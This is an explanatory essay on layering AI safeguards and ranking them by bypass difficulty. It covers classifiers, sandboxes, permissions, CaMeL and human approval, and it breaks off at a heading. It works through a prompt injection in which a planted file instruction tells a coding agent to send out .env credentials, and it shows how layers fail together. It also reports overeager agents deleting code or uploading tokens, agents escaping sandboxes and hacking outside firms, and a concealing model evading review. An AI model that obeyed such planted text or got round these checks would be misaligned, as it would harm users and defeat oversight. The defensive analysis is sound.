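# Layered safeguards for AI systems, and whether they can be ranked by how hard they are to bypass

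## What defence in depth means and how it reached AI safety

Defence in depth means protecting against one harm with several safeguards, so that the failure of one is not enough to cause the harm. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system, and each of several safeguards against the same harm is called a layer. A company that offers a chatbot may write rules into the model's instructions, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict the data and tools it can access, monitor usage for abuse, and keep staff ready to close accounts. Each of these measures sometimes fails, and the company relies on them not all failing at once. Soldiers and engineers used the idea long before AI developers did, and they did not all mean the same thing by a layer.

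### From trenches to reactors and computers

The military strategy of defence in depth aimed to delay an attacker. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes it as reliance on several lines of defence instead of a single strong one. The French and German armies of the First World War built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points on this principle. Each layer was a stretch of ground and the troops who held it. Commanders expected to lose some of that ground, and expected the enemy to lose men and time taking it.

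In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces how the term entered nuclear engineering. During the Second World War, the people responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, feared an explosive release of radiation, so they set up "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered the field in 1958, in a description of plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

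Nuclear engineers ended up with two kinds of layer. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes four physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world, and five successive levels of protection that keep those barriers working:

- preventing abnormal operation
- detecting and controlling it when it occurs
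- handling the accidents that the plant's designers planned for
- keeping a severe accident from getting worse
- responding to the emergency outside the plant

Each level takes effect when the one before it fails. The later levels are meant to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. Drouin and colleagues found that even NRC documents had never defined defence in depth consistently, because different writers adapted the term to suit their own documents.

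In computer security, a layer is a control in an information system. It may be physical (a locked server room), technical (encryption, a login check) or administrative (a policy on who may hold which password). The US National Security Agency promoted this version of defence in depth, which brings back the opponent that reactor safety had mostly left out. Drouin and colleagues write that designers protecting nuclear sites against both intruders and hackers arrange the layers so that an attacker who breaches one faces the next.

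Most people now associate defence in depth with the Swiss cheese model of accidents, which James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, proposed in 1990. Each slice of cheese is one of an organisation's defences, and the holes are its weaknesses. Some holes are immediate errors, such as a nurse picking up the wrong drug. Others, such as the decision to store two drugs in similar packaging side by side, lie dormant for years. The holes constantly change size and position, and an accident happens when they briefly line up through every slice. Reason's layers were broader than the reactor engineers' because they included people, procedures and management as well as equipment.

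### Misses, false alarms and what makes layers independent

Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant for its customers and wants to prevent it from disclosing one customer's account details to another. The bank uses three layers. A rule, meaning a text instruction for the model to follow, limits the conversation to the logged-in customer's account. A classifier, a separate model or program that labels inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not, checks each answer before the customer sees it. A permission, a limit that software outside the model enforces, restricts the assistant's database queries to that customer's records.

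The bank tests the classifier on 200 answers that contain somebody else's details and on 1,000 ordinary ones. The classifier lets through 10 of the 200, a miss rate of 5%, and blocks 30 of the 1,000 ordinary answers, a false-alarm rate of 3%. Making the classifier stricter lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. A classifier that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero but would make the assistant useless.

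Bypassing a safeguard means getting the harmful result despite it, either by defeating it or by going round it. Someone can defeat the classifier by obtaining the details in a form it fails to recognise, or go round it by having the assistant put them in an e-mail, which the classifier never checks. The 5% figure covers only the first kind of bypass, and only for answers like the 200 in the test.

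How much a further layer adds depends on three properties that people often confuse, including redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means having another copy. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship, which is less likely to lose all power with four reasonably reliable engines than with one, however much effort went into perfecting that one. Diversity means having a different mechanism. If some of the engines run on nuclear steam and others on diesel, a total failure is even less likely, because a defect in one design leaves the other running.

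Layers fail independently when one layer's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Duplicating layers and using different types can both help, but neither guarantees independence. For example, two engines of different types will both stop if they are in the same compartment and it floods. A fault, condition or attack that makes several layers fail together is called a common cause.

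The bank's layers can fail to be independent in several ways. A second copy of the classifier would help if the first one's server crashed, but it would let through the same ten answers. A classifier from another supplier might catch some of them, but it might not if both suppliers trained on similar examples. The permission works differently from the classifier, but if both use the same login record to check whose account is open, one wrong entry defeats both. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if the layers are independent.

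Nuclear engineers design for independence and then check for it. The IAEA group called it a key element of the approach and singled out fire, flooding and earthquakes, which can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. Engineers therefore physically separate duplicate safety systems. For some events, such as the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, the group accepted that independent levels may not be feasible and asked for extra precautions in materials, inspection and safety margins. Later IAEA guidance on small modular reactors still calls for adequate independence between the levels.

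### Accidents, attackers and the model itself

AI safeguards face failures from three sources: accidents, human attackers and the model itself. Accidents involve no adversary. A server might crash, an employee might set a permission wrongly, or the model might cause harm without any indication that it is doing so. Human attackers try to get something the developer wants to withhold. The model itself is the source when it acts against its developer's intentions unprompted.

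Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the field along almost the same lines, distinguishing mistakes, misuse and misalignment by who, if anyone, is the adversary. An AI agent that burns out a power line because it has no information about overdue maintenance has made a mistake. A hacker who uses an AI system to attack infrastructure is misusing it. Misalignment means that the system "knowingly" causes harm the developer did not intend, and the paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases the model picked up in training. The categories can mix, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company. The paper also names structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems and which no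 single developer can do much about.

In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a new model after incidents caused by the model's own misbehaviour, and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies.

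The source of a failure matters because the Swiss cheese model describes accidents. If holes open and close by chance, they will seldom line up, and adding a slice makes this rarer still. But attackers try something, see how the system responds, and change their next attempt. Unlike the shifting holes in Reason's model, the holes in a deployed classifier stay the same between attempts until its developer updates it. Attackers can also share what they find. The average frequency of holes is therefore a poor guide to safety against attackers, which depends on whether any path leads through all the layers and how hard it is to find.

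*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own results on prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the success rate was falling, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, that would correspond to a success rate of roughly 7% per try. Real attackers learn between tries, so the 7% is only a rough conversion, but it shows how a safeguard that stops more than nine attempts in ten can still fail against someone who tries repeatedly.

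The same difficulty affects testing. Shah and colleagues point out that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer, so a developer that fails to break its own system has not shown that others will fail. They propose giving the red team, the people who attack the system on the developer's behalf, an unfair advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them.

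The presence of an opponent can also change what counts as a layer. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the successive physical barriers around a nuclear site are not independent layers, because each one only detects or delays an intruder and so depends on somebody responding. Monitoring an AI system similarly depends on somebody acting on the alerts.

Much of the model's own behaviour may be as haphazard as an accident, but a capable model pursuing its own aim could look for holes as an attacker does, and it would start from inside the defences. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider. If the model does pursue such an aim, its training has failed, so the safeguards outside the model have to work without help from that training.

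### How AI developers and official reports took up the idea

OpenAI's undated statement *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles and cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as models. OpenAI's aim is that every defence would have to fail before an incident could occur. The layers include several kinds of safety training, monitoring after release, intelligence gathered from public sources, and information security. OpenAI says it tests the components both individually and end to end. It calls the benefit "redundancy", although most of the layers are different mechanisms and so provide diversity in the sense used above.

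Google DeepMind's design varies with the adversary. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues combine measures in the model (training it to refuse and, if possible, removing the dangerous capability) with measures around it (monitoring, and access for vetted users only), which they describe as defence in depth. Their first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that does what its developers want. Their second is to use monitoring and access control to limit the damage if that training fails.

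The official literature moved in the same direction within about a year. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which an international group of experts prepared after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, called defence in depth helpful for managing the risks of general-purpose AI and added that multiple independent and overlapping layers "may be advisable". In their November update, Bengio and colleagues reported that developers were adopting the strategy, and arranged the layers by stage: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience. The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), suggests that preventing some harms may require defence in depth because individual safeguards have clear limits. Its example is a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors.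 *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) called defence in depth the prevailing framework, on the ground that no single safeguard had proved sufficient.

Both editions of the international report illustrate the idea with infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes, but together they cut the risk substantially. Both editions also warn that layering suits accidents, malfunctions and malicious use better than systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. Both describe the layers as "independent", which is a large assumption. A nuclear regulator would ask for evidence of that independence, and Bengio and colleagues themselves report that evidence on how well AI safeguards work across real uses is limited.

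*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for using several techniques rather than searching for an extremely dependable one, since no single technique guarantees enough safety. It also examines correlated failure, the tendency of different techniques to fail under the same conditions. The more their failures coincide, the less protection each additional layer adds.

Someone judging a layered design therefore needs to know how much protection the layers give together, measured by their joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. They also need to know whether the layers can be ranked by bypass difficulty, meaning the time, skill, money, access and attempts that a specified attacker needs. For example, they need to know whether the bank can justifiably call its permission harder to bypass than its rule.

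## Listing the layers and what each one depends on

A list of layers starts from one specific harm, because a safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a poison may do nothing to stop it from deleting a database. For example, a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, edits them and runs commands, to fix a failing test. One of the project's files contains a planted instruction to send the contents of `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and access keys, to an outside web address. The harm is that the agent leaks these credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses almost the same example to explain the safeguards in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

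For each relevant safeguard, an assessor needs to know its inputs, what makes the decision, its outputs, what it relies on and how it usually fails. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find these safeguards by following an agent through its work. It places filters on what the agent takes in, checks on its plans, permission gates and sandboxes on its actions, anomaly detection after it has acted, and tamper-evident logs throughout. An assessor must add the safeguards that come before the agent starts work, such as choices about training data, and those that deal with people, such as account checks.

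### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can leave material on a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model learns less about it. This safeguard limits what the model can do instead of blocking requests. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove such a model's refusal training and ignore the developer's filters, but they would have to train the model further to add the missing skill.

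The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in autumn 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had found the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the ability to security material in the general data of a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

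Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. For comparison, the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

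Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. A model that gets enough practice at ordinary programming seems to pick up much of the skill anyway. This is the characteristic weakness of data removal, which works only to the extent that the dangerous skill is separate from the useful ones.

Later tests confirmed how much hacking ability remained after the data removal. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the released model with a restricted Anthropic model from June 2026 on simulated company networks. The two performed about equally on three new networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests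 find*, reports that each successful attack cost about $42. Martin also points out that Anthropic limits access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, which Moonshot cannot do for a model that people run on their own computers. Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was less capable than closed models that had already been public for at least three months. That defence concerns how much the release adds to the hacking ability already available, and it is no reason to count the data removal as a strong layer.

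### Refusal training and rules in the prompt

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of them with suitable refusals and by rewarding answers that reviewers rate as safe. During use, everything in the model's context (the text it is working from) can affect whether it refuses. It may refuse, comply or partly comply, and its response to the same request may vary.

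Refusal training relies on the model recognising the harm, so it tends to fail when a harmful step looks like ordinary work. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, agents deleted shared versions of a project's code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls this overeagerness. The agents were trying to help with legitimate tasks, and none of the requests called for a refusal.

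Models differ in how well they resist planted instructions without other protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. With the agents' outside safeguards switched off, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so neither figure predicts how often attacks tuned to the tested model would succeed.

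A rule in the prompt depends on the same model. A team using Claude Code can put standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, for example that the agent must never send credentials outside the company. According to Anthropic's documentation, such instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. The rule and the planted instruction are both text in the model's context. If the model mistakes the planted text for a legitimate part of the task, it can ignore the rule and act against its refusal training in the same step.

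Rules are still worth writing because they take almost no effort to write, can cover situations that nobody could express in code, and reduce how often the agent attempts something that another layer has to stop. Product terms can be misleading. Claude Code's "permission rules" are permissions rather than rules, because software enforces them regardless of what the model outputs.

### Input and output classifiers

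In a chatbot, an input classifier checks the user's message and an output classifier checks the reply. An agent needs checks elsewhere too, because harmful text can arrive in a file and the harmful result can be an action. Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking the developer to approve each step, has classifiers at both points.

The input classifier, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If the content looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning but does not block the content. The warning helps only if the main model acts on it, so the probe is less independent of that model than it would appear in a diagram of the system.

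The action classifier is a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's original account, that can block actions based on written criteria. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of files. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and planted text does not reach it directly. However, the classifier also cannot see where details came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

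Anthropic tested giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's explanations and the tool results, it performed worse on overeager actions. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning then reviews whatever the first one flagged.

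| Stages in use | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check cuts false alarms by a factor of about twenty but roughly triples the misses. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

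Anthropic has since added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending secrets outside. Despite the name, this safeguard still depends on the classifier recognising that an action belongs in the category.

These miss rates apply only to actions the classifier checks. By default, it does not check file reads, searches, or edits inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that developers can review project edits through version control, which records changes to the code. If the agent copied a credential into a source file, the classifier would therefore check only a later attempt to send that file somewhere.

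An AI reviewer may examine only a small share of an agent's actions. In Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a separate AI agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of planted-instruction attacks that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model concealing its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions wouldn't be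 reviewed.

### Permissions and sandboxes

A permission check compares the agent's requested action with a list to determine whether to allow it. Text in a file cannot influence this comparison, but the check depends on the list covering every route to the harm.

Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that require approval, then allow rules, so an allow rule can never create an exception to a deny rule. If a developer denies access to `.env`, the rule blocks the agent's built-in file tools and the common commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. The University of Vermont, in guidance on the product, describes these as two paths to the same files and warns that controlling one does not automatically control the other. Anthropic says that a rule matching the text of a command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

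A sandbox blocks more of these routes because the operating system applies the limits to every process, whatever command started it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default write only in its workspace and has no network access. The cloud version supplies credentials while the working environment is being prepared and removes them before the agent starts, so an agent that followed a planted instruction to publish one of them would no longer have it.

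Sandboxes often fail because they are misconfigured. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records an incident that year in which a configuration flaw gave a model under test access to the internet. Sandboxes can also fail through routes that somebody opened on purpose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits e-mail, where a misled agent could send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A coding agent allowed to upload code to a hosting site poses the same risk. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows a set of expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

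### Separating instructions from data in code

A list of permitted destinations says nothing about why the agent is sending something, or whether the idea came from the user or from a file. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tracks exactly that. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. It does not read untrusted files, web pages or messages.
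2. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an address in an e-mail, a quarantined model reads the text and returns that value. The quarantined model has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in code checks the tool, the values passed to it and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

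Text in an untrusted file cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. This is stronger than a low miss rate because it does not depend on any model recognising an attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all planted-instruction attacks on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers try to misdirect agents that use tools, with comparable performance on the ordinary tasks.

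Planted text can still change a value. If the user asks the agent to send a test report to the address in the project's documentation, an attacker who can edit the documentation can supply the address. The plan correctly includes a step that sends something, so the attack is blocked only if someone has written a policy that refuses addresses from untrusted sources. CaMeL also trusts the user's request and the output of some tools, and its guarantees don't cover an attacker who controls either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that several features of Python, including its loose handling of data types, make it hard to prove where information can flow.

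Another limitation is that each CaMeL policy examines a single call at the moment it happens. It has no natural way to express a requirement about the whole task, such as closing every incident ticket before finishing. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, converts the plan into a map of every state the program could pass through and checks the map before any tool runs. One of its policies for payments reads:

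AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that came from an untrusted source. Under the policy, the agent must never send money if untrusted text supplied the recipient or the amount. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted label among them. If a plan breaks a policy, the checker returns the offending path and the planning model tries again. The map simplifies loops by allowing for more repetitions than may occur. As a result, the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan, but no violations are hidden.

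Both designs suit tasks whose steps are clear from the request, but a coding agent often learns what to do next by reading the code. If the planner reads the files, any text planted in them reaches it and the guarantee no longer holds. Otherwise, it has to plan a repair for code it has not read. Permissions and sandboxes are easier to fit around a coding agent, but they leave more decisions to someone else.

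### Human approval

The person who approves an action is usually the developer. In Claude Code's manual mode, the software displays a proposed command and waits for a yes or no. This depends on the developer understanding the command and paying attention, and people stop paying attention when nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts in its first account of auto mode and 97% in its August 2026 account.

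A high approval rate alone proves little, since most commands deserve approval. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the action classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose. This may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but it does not explain the decline over a session as easily.

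People do examine some requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. They surely rejected some plans over quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that having a reviewer make a few meaningful decisions is a different safeguard from having them click through a hundred prompts.

Requiring approval can also weaken the other layers. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switch to a mode with no sandbox, or write permissions so broad that they cover almost any command. Anthropic's figures show that in June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit arbitrary code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. A design that seems strict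 can therefore leave users with fewer working layers than a more lenient one.

Both companies now offer an AI reviewer in place of most human approvals. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". An assessor should therefore list the human and the AI reviewer as alternatives and count only the one in use.

### Account checks, monitoring and response

Account checks control who may use a system and which of its abilities they can use. A company's staff or software reviews evidence of a customer's identity or purpose, then grants or refuses access. These checks fail when a dangerous person uses a respectable account, and they do not apply to an attacker who plants text in a file for a legitimate user to open.

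Monitoring uses records of what people and agents did to produce alerts, so it depends on those records existing. Codex can log conversations, approval decisions and tool results, but customers have to turn on log export, and the text of users' prompts is redacted unless they change that too. Monitoring also depends on somebody responding to the alerts. TechInformed reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that, before connecting an agent to real data, an organisation should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

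Some responses are automatic. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the session if nobody is there to ask. This limits how long a misled agent can keep trying different routes to the same result. Other responses limit the damage afterwards. For example, an administrator who learns quickly that a credential has leaked can cancel it before an attacker uses it.

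### Following the planted instruction

In the coding-agent case, the agent reads the planted text and later tries to send out the credential, but few layers receive information about both steps.

| Layer | Receives the planted text? | Receives the attempt to publish? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of training data | Never | Never | Nothing, since sending a file is ordinary programming |
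| Refusal training and prompt rules | Yes | Yes, because the model proposes it | Decline |
| Input probe | Yes | No | Warn the main model |
| Deny rule for `.env` | No | Only the step of opening the file | Block the routes it recognises |
| Sandbox with network limits | No | Yes | Block destinations that are not permitted |
| Action classifier | No | Yes, if the action is one it reviews | Block |
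| Human approver | Only by opening the file | Only if a prompt appears | Reject |
| Account checks | Never | Never | Nothing, since the developer is a genuine user |
| Monitoring and response | If the logs include tool results | Afterwards | Cancel the credential |

The agent opens the file without anyone's approval because Claude Code permits reading automatically. The probe may attach a warning. The defense then depends on the main model, the only layer that can connect the suspicious text with the action it leads to. If the model follows the instruction, the remaining layers have to stop the resulting request based on the request alone.

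A safeguard can often stop an attack without seeing the planted text that caused it. Anthropic argues that its action classifier does not need that text, because sending secret settings to an outside address conflicts with a request to fix a test, whatever prompted it. A sandbox without network access does not need the text either. But both layers become much less useful if the user has asked for an upload, because the harmful action then resembles a permitted one and they do not receive the text that would reveal the difference. In a CaMeL-style design, the interpreter would have a record that the destination came from an untrusted file, even though it had not judged the text.

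Two of the nine rows, training data removal and account checks, don't protect against this harm. They may be good safeguards against other harms, but listing them here makes the design appear to have more layers of protection than it does.

### Finding layers that are really one

The remaining rows may still depend on the same things. The next table lists each layer and what it depends on for a hypothetical company whose developers run a coding agent from vendor A on their own laptops, each with their own settings.

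| Layer | Deciding model | Training data | Vendor | Configuration | Account in control | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Main model | A's | A | None | A's staff | None |
| Prompt rules | Main model | A's | A | Project instructions | Developer | None |
| Input probe | Probe, then main model | A's | A | Agent settings | Developer | None |
| Action classifier | Second model | A's, probably overlapping | A | Agent settings | Developer | Developer, after repeated blocks |
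| Deny rules | None | None | A | Agent settings | Developer | None |
| Sandbox | None | None | A and the operating system's maker | Agent settings | Developer | Developer, for exceptions |
| Human approval, when in use | None | None | A | Agent settings | Developer | Developer |
| Monitoring and response | None | None | The company | Logging settings | Administrator | Security staff |

An assessor looks for repeated entries in each column and asks what single event would disable every layer that shares an entry. In the model column, refusal training, prompt rules and the probe's warning all depend on the main model's decision. If planted text has misled that model, all three can fail together, so for this harm they are closer to one layer with three parts.

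The configuration column shows a different group of five layers, which depend on agent settings that the developer can change. Codex, for example, has a single option that switches off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Claude Code users can install extensions called mods, and if the organisation has imposed neither central settings nor a business login, a mod can approve an action that a deny rule refused. It can also overrule a hook, which is a check that the user or organisation has written. A company that counts the deny rule and the hook as two layers could therefore lose both when a user installs one mod.

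A shared vendor is harder to interpret. The agent and its action classifier may both come from Anthropic and have been trained on similar material, so they could make the same mistake about what counts as a user's consent. But the classifier does not receive the planted text, which removes one obvious way for them to fail together. A repeated entry in the table is a possible common cause of failure, and testing is needed to measure how often it makes layers fail together.

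The automated layers also depend on the developer, who approves exceptions to the sandbox and takes over from the action classifier after repeated blocks. The developer's attention fades with each prompt, and these layers rely on it when something may already be going wrong.

The number of separate layers the company has depends on the event. The deny rules, the sandbox and the action classifier are separate obstacles to planted text that misleads the main model, but they count as one layer against a developer who switches everything off to finish a job. The company can separate them by moving the settings into central management, where Claude Code lets an administrator prohibit the mode without permission prompts and, by default, keeps a mod from reversing a deny rule. All three then depend on the administrator's account, which fewer people can misuse but which affects every laptop at once.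 A network filter outside the laptops, run by another team, would still work if the developer's settings or the administrator's account failed.

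## Measuring how hard one safeguard is to bypass

The company's list shows which obstacles stand between the planted instruction and the leaked credential, but not how much effort an attacker would need to bypass each one. For the action classifier, that effort depends on the attacker's access. A dishonest employee at the keyboard sees every refusal and can reword the request until one gets through, while an outsider who can only plant text in a project file never learns whether the classifier blocked anything. The employee may need an afternoon to bypass a classifier that the outsider could not bypass in a month.

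### What a statement of difficulty has to contain

A useful statement of how hard a safeguard is to bypass therefore specifies the attacker's skill, their access to the system, and the time and money they can spend. It also names one specific harm, as the list of layers does.

A statement of how hard a safeguard is to bypass needs to identify the safeguard's exact version and settings. Claude Code's action classifier missed about three times as many attempts to send data out with both of its checks running as with the quick one alone, so the product's name isn't enough to show which miss rate applies. The statement also needs a date. In *Scheme Note 22* (2022), the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security asks evaluators to search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed between their search and the final version of their report.

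Finally, the measurement needs a definition of a successful bypass. An attacker who gets past a classifier may still receive a poor answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this at Anthropic using two methods that attackers had used to disguise requests and replies. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under the two methods. The same classifier will therefore be rated weaker if an assessor counts any answer as a success than if they count only answers good enough to act on.

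### Choosing a unit

Cunningham and colleagues tested the latest version of the classifiers that keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours to discover. These figures describe the same result but give very different impressions of how hard the classifiers are to bypass.

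| Unit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate within a fixed budget | Half of attacks succeed within ten tries | What the hundredth try would add |
| Attempts | One bypass in 198,000 attempts | The thought behind each attempt |
| Expert hours | One bypass in 1,736 hours of everyone's work | Differences in skill between testers |
| Money | A top reward of $35,000 that nobody earned | Attackers who want something other than the reward |
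| Time to first bypass | 30 hours for the attack that worked | The work of everyone who failed |

The right unit depends on the decision. The total hours are more useful to a developer who wants to know how often bypasses will turn up among thousands of would-be attackers. Someone worried about a single skilled and patient attacker learns more from the 30 hours, though it took many testers to find one who succeeded.

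The number of attempts matters most when each one is risky, for example because the provider closes accounts after a few blocked requests. These testers had permission to attack and averaged about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that software sent many of them. A real attacker who lost an account every few tries could not work at that pace.

### Fixed tools and fixed time

Makers of safes dealt with this problem long ago by specifying the attacker's tools and time. In the rating system of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, a TL-15 safe has withstood 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools and portable power tools. A TL-30 safe has withstood 30 minutes against a wider set of tools that includes cutting wheels and power saws. Ratings that begin with TRTL add cutting torches. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, not while they pause to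 think or change tools.

If guards reach the building within ten minutes of an alarm, a safe rated to withstand 15 minutes of attack gives them enough time, provided the burglars' tools are no better than the testers'. The rating doesn't cover burglars who have explosives or know the combination.

iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* describes a similar European standard for computer security, which sets the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task in advance. Fixing the effort makes the cost of an evaluation predictable and its results easier to compare. AI developers have no standard kit of attack tools, and tools for attacking AI systems change much faster than drills do.

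A rating of this kind gives a lower limit. The safe held for 30 minutes, but it might have opened after 31 minutes or 300. Similarly, "no bypass found in *N* hours" means only that people with the testers' skills and access would need more effort than the testers spent, and someone with a better idea might need less.

An assessor can make the limit more precise by assuming that bypasses turn up at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of finding none in *N* hours is then e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. After *N* hours without a bypass, the assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average effort per bypass is at least *N*/3 hours. But this assumption makes a hundred people working for an hour each equivalent to one person working for a hundred hours, which is plainly wrong when the task is to find a new attack.

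### Scoring an attack with the Common Criteria

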